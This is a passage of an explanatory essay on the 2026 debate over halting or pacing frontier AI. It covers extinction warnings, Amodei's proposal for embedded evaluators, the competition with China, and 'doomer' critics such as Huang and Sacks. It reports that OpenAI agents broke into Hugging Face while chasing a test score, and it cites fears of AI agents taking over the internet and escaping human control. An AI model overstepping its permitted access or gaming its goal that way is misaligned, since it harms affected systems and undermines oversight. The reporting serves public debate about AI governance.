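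These arguments could also support a slowdown, but *Stop AI Now*, an essay by a former student of Bengio's, explains why some campaigners want a halt. It borrows Bengio's image of driving into fog that may hide a cliff, where only a very slow driver could see the edge in time to stop. The Hugging Face break-in offers evidence for both sides, since it was a visible warning well before any catastrophe, but OpenAI was slow to notice it. When Amodei proposed pacing the frontier, Krueger called the idea "very, very welcome" but told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, that the plans were "not going far enough, fast enough." He wants an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.

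The campaigners do not expect companies to stop by themselves. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt cites this in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* but sees no sign that the companies can or will pause. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on September 23, 2026, Bengio said that the race resulted from the companies' own choices and that they could slow down, but that "we shouldn't count on it."

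Two weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) appealed to the companies' employees, addressing researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He acknowledged good reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

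Bengio's appeal was partly meant to recruit people. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that such groups lacked time and "people like you." He therefore wants AI research to continue, but at different organizations. If the most careful people left, the companies might carry on with less careful ones, so the effect of his advice depends on how hard the careful ones would be to replace.

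Bengio thinks governments will act only if enough people understand the danger and demand it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe governments could then agree on a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, published on their book's website, they argue that any state that understood the threat would want a treaty, because building a superintelligence would kill the builder too. They note that even North Korea, which developed nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them. Signatories would monitor one another and might have to use military force against a country that insisted on building a superintelligence. As a precedent, they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025.

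Krueger suggested to Mattila that the most robust way to end the race would be to stop producing advanced AI chips. Factories and data centers are easier to find than software, but he accepts that a moratorium would face serious obstacles. Takvim's *Yapay zekayı durdurmalıyız* reports that he cited rivalry between countries, companies' heavy investments and the fear that some states would continue development in secret.

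How well the treaty would hold depends on how likely leaders think extinction is. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse. But Soares describes the mainstream view among researchers as only that rushing to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction. A government that accepted only that view could still be tempted to cheat.

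Other campaigners' arguments do not depend on extinction being nearly certain. Bengio wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." In Common Dreams' *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, Krueger asked how any benefit could be worth the "one-in-six chance of doom" that the average researcher assigns. His figure is close to the mean in AI Impacts' surveys but well above the median of 5% or 10%. Even 5% would be an extraordinary risk to impose on people who have not agreed to it, though an estimate that low makes the treaty harder to enforce than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

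The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. Treaties slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but North Korea still got them, and the world survived. The book itself argues that nobody would survive if even one country built superintelligence, so this treaty could not fail even once. Bengio pointed out that the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control in 1946, but the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

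A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable systems. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, accepts in *Stop!* (2026) that advanced AI could save lives and that stopping might cause short-term economic pain. He argues that specialized systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can deliver much of the benefit. He adds that people have barely begun to use existing models.

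### Why they speak bluntly

If halting AI development depends on public pressure, people who fear a catastrophe have to tell the public so. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay by Soares, urges people to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often," especially if they work in policy. Soares thinks listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so they are more likely to take the risk of extinction seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat than if the speaker seems ashamed of believing in it. He also suspects that many colleagues mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the message would be badly received.

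Krueger told Canada's parliament that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo topic and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

People who work on AI safety disagree about tactics. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, one group favors a moderate tone to keep its connections with universities, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and would respond to a clear case. Both groups say what they believe, and each also thinks its own message is better public relations. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that if the book did not help bring about a treaty shutting AI down, any other result would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death," a remark that The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes.

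The spread of Coxon's thread is some evidence that blunt warnings work, though a message can reach people without persuading them. The moderate group could also point out that its connections matter more once politicians start drafting laws.

### A coalition with different aims

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who rarely appear together, including Bengio, Hinton, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry. Steve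 Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, also signed. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures.

The signatories did not all read the statement the same way. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording allows both readings, which probably helped attract so many signatures. The statement also applies to superintelligence, not to the next model a company trains, so people would still have to agree on when a system came too close. Krueger's moratorium would avoid that problem by stopping all frontier development.

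| Who | What they want to stop | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Development of superintelligence anywhere | A treaty, with military force as a last resort |
| Krueger | All frontier AI development | An immediate international moratorium with no end date |
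| Bengio, at the UN | Systems that could cause large-scale harm | Licenses, and proof of safety before training and release |
| Sanders | Development of superintelligence | A permanent ban, and a treaty with China to pause advanced AI |
| Humans First letter | Release of untested frontier models | Government testing and approval first |

The conservative group Humans First was behind the letter that Trump's allies sent him in May 2026. Bannon and dozens of pastors and regional activists signed it. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the letter compared powerful AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. The signatories worried about cyberattacks, bioweapons, election integrity and the military. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump* also quotes their complaint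 about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

The left has its own reasons for wanting a halt. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) argues that AI gives governments new tools for surveillance, corporations more power over workers and armies new ways to automate killing. It proposes a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until enforceable standards exist, and points out that data centers need land, permits and electricity, which gives local people some leverage. Like MIRI, it warns about systems that no one controls, but it gives equal weight to the danger of a system that perfectly obeys a dictator or a profit-seeking company. Solving alignment would not remove that second danger and might make it worse.

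Both wings came to the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026, a week after Coxon's resignation. The Future of Life Institute organized it, and nearly 300 people attended, including clergy, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that the two men spoke one after the other. Sanders said AI might escape human control and that he hoped Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced development. Bannon said "We're not doomers" and demanded that the laboratories send all Chinese nationals home.

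Bannon and Sanders agreed about the industry's power. Bannon told the audience that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs," and Sanders challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs (political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) against candidates who favor strong rules. But Bannon wanted to "quarantine" every part of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home, according to Curi (2026) in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that proposed export controls and visa restrictions, Gold (2026) reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

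This is a serious problem for the argument for a halt, because a halt requires China's agreement. Cutting off chips might slow Chinese developers, and some people may see it as leverage, but a treaty would need the two governments to inspect each other's facilities. Sanders had taken the opposite approach in April, when he brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for cooperation. The coalition therefore looks better suited to getting safety tests required at home than to stopping AI development worldwide.

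Some Americans who fear AI are reluctant to regulate it, even domestically. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, an advocate of limited government says he shares nearly all of Sanders's fears but expects to disagree with him about remedies, because he thinks sweeping rules usually create more problems than they solve. Others have moved toward supporting a halt. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a federal agency for AI in July. The day after Coxon's thread, he said this did not go far enough and backed a pause, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*.

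### Predictions that do not come true

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it for spam and propaganda. It released the full model about nine months later and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse." As The Indian Express notes, critics now cite this as proof that AI laboratories overestimate the worst case. In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, similarly complained that people had predicted "extreme things" that "haven't come to fruition." Repeated false alarms may make the public more likely to ignore later warnings, even if they are correct.

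These examples do little to weaken the case for a halt. The fear about GPT-2 concerned misuse, and it came from a company that kept developing AI. Lehane's complaint appears in Angelo (2026), *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, which is largely about forecasts of mass unemployment, several of them by AI executives. Three months after Lehane complained, his company's models broke into Hugging Face. Bengio writes that researchers had predicted, years or even decades earlier, most of the harms now appearing.

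Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection by separating "hard calls" from "easy calls." A person who plays chess against Stockfish, a very strong program, cannot predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Similarly, they say, nobody can forecast when superintelligence will arrive or how it would defeat people, but that people would lose is an easy call. This is a fair reply to anyone who mocks a missed date. But it also puts a heavy burden on skeptics, because only a safe superintelligence could prove the prediction wrong.

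Campaigners who give dates take a bigger risk, because critics will have good reason to trust the next prediction less if those dates pass uneventfully. Krueger says humanity may have only a few years left to act, and he cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to be improving itself by mid-2027.

### Violence

In April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Authorities then found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would cause human extinction and threatened murder. Around the same time, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a sign reading "no data centers." Angelo's article covers both attacks and the social media comments that cheered the first.

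Lehane responded by asking people to tone down their language. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences." He criticized both those who promised a life of leisure and "the doomers," who in his view have a "very negative and dark view of humanity." He thought AI companies needed to explain much better how the technology would help people.

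If the allegations are correct, the manifesto ties the attack on Altman's home to fear of extinction. The sign in Indiana points instead to the separate anger over data centers. Two incidents cannot show whether blunter warnings produce more violence, but the concern has some basis. Someone who believes that everyone is about to die, and that governments will do nothing, may decide that ordinary moral limits no longer apply.

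In their writings, the campaigners put their hopes in governments. Bengio told CBS News that people should not fall into "desperation and powerlessness," because in a democracy they can demand action. Yudkowsky and Soares accept violence, including war, but only by states enforcing a treaty after clear warnings. By their account of the race, private attacks would also be pointless, because killing one executive would leave every competitor free to continue.

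Krueger rejects the charge of holding a dark view of humanity. In his Common Dreams article that spring, he wrote that accelerationists were often the ones openly hoping for humanity's demise. His example was an employee of Elon Musk's xAI who called a commenter "selfish" for wanting their child to live rather than have AI wipe people out. xAI fired the employee, so the example only weakly supports a claim about accelerationists in general.

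A quieter campaign might not have kept the idea from the attacker, because Altman himself had written about machines wiping people out and had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

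## The case for warning while continuing to build

Like Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the 2023 statement warning of extinction and has kept building AI. He has since given the fullest defense of doing both. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

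On this view, a careful company that also succeeds commercially can reduce the risk from everyone's systems, because rivals adopt its practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei calls this a "race to the top." He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He admits that a leading company has the most influence on its rivals, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

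The defense depends on the claim that others will build advanced AI anyway. If Anthropic could end the danger by withdrawing, its good example would be unnecessary. Amodei thinks stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

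### Why Amodei changed his mind about speed

On September 12, 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He wrote that studying them to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks another year or two of such research, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

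Two developments persuaded Amodei that the industry needed this time. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The Hugging Face break-in then made him fear that more capable agents with equally poor alignment could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

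By his reasoning, a slowdown would be most useful when companies have the most reason to avoid one. It becomes useful only once models are capable enough to study, and by then they are also helping to build their successors and earning their makers a great deal of money.

### What pacing means

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue, and he expects progress to still seem fast. His plan has three steps, each requiring cooperation from more people than the one before.

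A company can take the first step alone by admitting embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside organization but work inside the company with roughly the same access as its own risk team. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

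In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step is global coordination, including with China. Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons, and then require tests before release. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. He considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify.

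Meanwhile, he would keep denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He also wants governments to act against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, model theft, and unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's output. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

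The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded by accusing Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system," according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, raises a related problem using a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome of the model, the leader pauses and the other player sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the player behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not change its view. On this analysis, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more for an agreement than export controls, but the columnist notes that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

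### The lead as a budget

Amodei argues that the United States can slow down for the sake of safety, but only by as much time as it leads China. If American companies slowed down by more than that, he says, Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious risk to national security.

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead, meaning its rival would need nine months at its usual speed to match the leader's current models. The leader then slows down enough to lose six months of progress. For simplicity, suppose it makes no progress at all for six months.

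| What the rival does during those six months | Progress it makes, in months at its usual speed | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its usual speed | 6 | 3 months |
| Moves 50% faster by copying the leader | 9 | None |
| Moves 50% slower because it has fewer new models to copy | 3 | 6 months |

A recent ChinaTalk article, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by about nine months. It starts from the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, then adds two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer before release.

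The same article argues for the table's last row. Chinese companies train on American models' output, buy specialized data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and adopt methods others have already proved. The author compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less new material to copy. American companies could also keep developing models but release them later, which would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it.

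If this is right, the United States could slow down for longer than Amodei's warning implies, and might not need China's agreement first. But there is little evidence on how much Chinese companies gain from copying. They could also keep learning for some months from models already on the market, so the second row might describe the start of a slowdown and the third row a later stage.

Nobody has settled how large a lead the United States should keep. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer. Many wanted stricter export controls first, so that the country would feel safe enough to slow down. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit, since people can always find some way China seems to be catching up. One way to widen the lead is to speed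 up American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to restrain.

### Who agreed, and what they have done since

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rival leaders endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) points out that Musk did not say what Amodei was right about, and that days earlier he had dismissed Coxon's resignation as a setup. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access.

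Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and he did not offer to admit evaluators. He pointed instead to his July proposal for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise, like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

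Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, followed on September 13. *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) reports that he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but did not want a handful of organizations to control superintelligence. He asked for room for open-source models and for businesses to control the models they build with their own knowledge. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had already objected to the pacing campaign in July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*.

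None of the three rivals who endorsed the essay that weekend named a rate of progress, The New Indian Express notes, so their endorsement committed them to little. On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. Nadella attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the terms: internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator, and oversight by a committee of independent directors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force and sets no limit on speed.

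Anthropic has gone furthest toward keeping its promise. In October it gave office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, and it withholds customer data and the design of its models. Another evaluator, SecureBio, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

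At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

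OpenAI's record is thinner. It stopped training the model behind the break-in well before Amodei's essay, and it postponed its stock market listing until 2027, with Altman citing safety work. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's embedded evaluators as a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but withholding the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

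Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Hassabis had not promised to hold anything back, so this broke no commitment, but Google did not follow Anthropic's example on releases. Musk had promised nothing specific and signed the accord. Nadella had said Microsoft would publish the code of conduct for its own models and consult the public on it.

### "If we do not, others will"

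People who want a halt think this argument drives the race it describes. In September, Scott Bessent applied it to countries, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If every competitor reasons this way, each one's decision to continue gives the others a reason to continue.

Mowshowitz applies the point to Anthropic. He argues that a company that races to the front to set a good example also gives its rivals a reason to race, and he thinks Anthropic's example is still far too weak to justify that. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* quotes a simpler objection from Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote on the day of Amodei's essay that when you are racing toward a cliff, "You hit the brakes."

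The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI needed six more generations to escape human control, he argues, six waits would delay the catastrophe by only 84 days. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what competitors do, and he faults Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless a law also binds the others.

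Amodei replies that if Anthropic stopped unilaterally, it would lose its influence without ending the danger. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he calls even a six-week delay "very substantial." Events since September support both sides. Altman copied the commitment on evaluators within hours, which fits the idea of a race to the top, but Google kept releasing models.

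Other companies would probably keep building if the leader stopped, but the leader's choice could still make a difference. If followers advance partly by copying, as ChinaTalk argues, a leader that stopped would slow them down. A company at the front therefore has a weaker excuse for continuing than one trying to catch up.

Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would favor an indefinite pause if every country and company joined. Amodei could no longer cite the fear of being overtaken, and would have to rely on the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. That belief needs more support than he has given it, since Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

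### Whether a voluntary slowdown can hold

Other critics doubt that competitors can restrain themselves at all. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts biologists, who agreed on precautions for DNA research at the Asilomar conference in 1975, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic and OpenAI have been competing for the same customers and investors, which makes their position more like Boeing's.

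David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. Anthropic's later 14-day delay partly meets his challenge, but it also shows the limits of acting alone, because it is far shorter than the delay Amodei thinks the law should require.

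Coordinating a slowdown could be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they supply, and a regulator could see an agreement to improve products more slowly in much the same way. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow coordinated pacing. Amodei acknowledges the problem and wants the government to grant permission. The plan therefore depends on an administration that has rejected a slowdown, although the White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop common standards.

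Companies would also need a way to detect cheating. Nathan Lambert, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles, but The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles. A data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

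Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this within companies, since they could see what a satellite cannot. But a bank examiner works for the government, while Anthropic chose METR, gave it access and can still redact its reports. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company currently in the lead set the pace for everyone. Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He now wants Congress to require independent audits and embedded evaluators, while leaving states free to set stricter rules and injured people free to sue.

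## The case that doom talk weakens a country in the AI race

Dario Amodei and the campaigners for a halt disagree about how fast anyone should build AI, but they all want the public to hear that it could kill everyone. Some investors, executives and politicians think spreading this message is itself harmful. Their competitiveness argument is that extinction warnings lead a country to invest less in AI, use it less and regulate it more, while its rivals carry on. The best-known advocates of this argument in 2026 were Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump.

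### The links in the argument

The argument combines several claims, and few speakers make all of them. One is that pessimism about AI discourages investment. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, Huang complained that 90% of the messaging about AI was pessimistic. He thought this was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful, TechSpot reports. If he is right, the warnings make the danger they describe more likely.

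Another claim is that doom talk discourages people from using AI, and that a country gains little from a technology its people avoid. In July Huang said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). A Chinese account of a later interview, *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), says he thinks the United States should worry more about whether all its industries adopt AI than about whose models are strongest.

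Fear can also lead to laws. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen warned that alarm about AI would lead to rules protecting a cartel of large companies from start-ups. Vice President JD Vance and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made similar complaints in 2025.

Nathan Leamer, who runs the group Build American AI, argues in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that every server farm Americans do not build is one that China gets to build first. He writes that Chinese projects can go from planning to operation in months, while American ones take years.

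All of this matters much more if China keeps developing AI. "A moratorium does not pause AI," Leamer writes. "It pauses American AI." He expects Beijing to set the global rules afterward. TechRadar's *'I don't like it when doomers are out scaring people'* adds that China would probably pay less attention to safety, so people's worst fears might come true through Chinese models. On this account, a country that held back on AI out of fear would lose its lead and influence and still face the danger.

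| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Warnings scare off investment, including investment in safety | Huang |
| Warnings and pessimism slow the use of AI | Huang, Sacks |
| Alarm leads to rules that hurt the industry, especially start-ups | Andreessen, Vance, Sacks |
| Fear blocks data centers | Leamer, Sacks, Trump, Huang |
| China will continue, so the United States must win | Andreessen, Leamer, Sacks, Trump |

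One of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right. Leamer's line about server farms assumes that the two countries draw on the same limited supply. They may compete for engineers and foreign customers, but China gets no extra electricity when a county in Virginia turns down a data center, and US export controls stop it from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. His broader point about relative position still holds, because a country that stops advancing falls behind its rival if the rival continues. Extinction warnings may also have little effect on whether a data center is blocked, since most opponents object for more local reasons.

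### From Andreessen's essay to Davos

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. He published his essay on June 6, 2023, a week after the heads of three AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen told a podcast he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

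The essay covers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last, and recommends responding to it by enforcing existing laws against hacking, terrorism and other crimes, and by using AI for defense. He calls the fear of extinction a "category error." He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

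Andreessen turns to China only after dismissing the risk of extinction. He says its government sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad. He calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, and borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." The order matters because, when he recommends going as fast as possible, he doesn't have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of Chinese dominance.

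Andreessen's dismissal looks weaker than it did in 2023. The argument that people could lose control of AI does not require a machine to be alive, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing only a good result on a test. The writer Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor and then insists that AI is only code. Andreessen could answer that software can act patiently without feeling anything, but by the same reasoning it could also act destructively.

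Vance made this case to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that such conferences were often too averse to risk. According to the transcript, *Remarks* (Vance, 2025), he credited America's open regulatory environment with encouraging research and investment, and expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion in global AI spending in 2028. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting development would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead.

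Vance's best-known line was that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," and he went on to say that it will be won by building, from power plants to chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that he did not mean all safety concerns should "go out the window," as Hodges (2025) acknowledges in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden on developers to show that something is safe. Vance would put the burden on whoever wants to restrict it, the reverse of what Bengio asks for.

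Sacks singled out Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) recounts that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. On October 14, 2025, Sacks replied that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering." *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

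The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* reports that Hoffman, an investor, defended Anthropic and that Amodei published a rebuttal in which he aligned himself with Vance. Sacks's charge about effect does not depend on his charge about motive, because start-ups could struggle to comply with dozens of state laws even if Clark was sincere in his essay.

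At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said he feared that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 different state laws could make the United States lose the AI race, according to Bove (2026) in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. He cited a Stanford report in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

That gap does not show which came first. People who see AI improving their lives may become optimists, in which case trying to make the public more optimistic would do little for the race. Sacks's opponents were also not the only source of pessimism. Bove notes that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had called for limits on data centers the month before.

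### Jensen Huang

Huang's most quoted lines oversimplify his views. On No Priors he said that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world, but also that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists. In March he told the newsletter Stratechery that genuinely warning people was different from "creating rhetoric that scares people." Ma (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* that in May Huang accused some chief executives of having a "God complex" about AI and argued that their warnings could lead to shortages of critical workers.

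Jensen Huang became blunter from July, when he called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense." On September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, he suggested that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear because it had products to launch, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Later that month he said in a CBS interview that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

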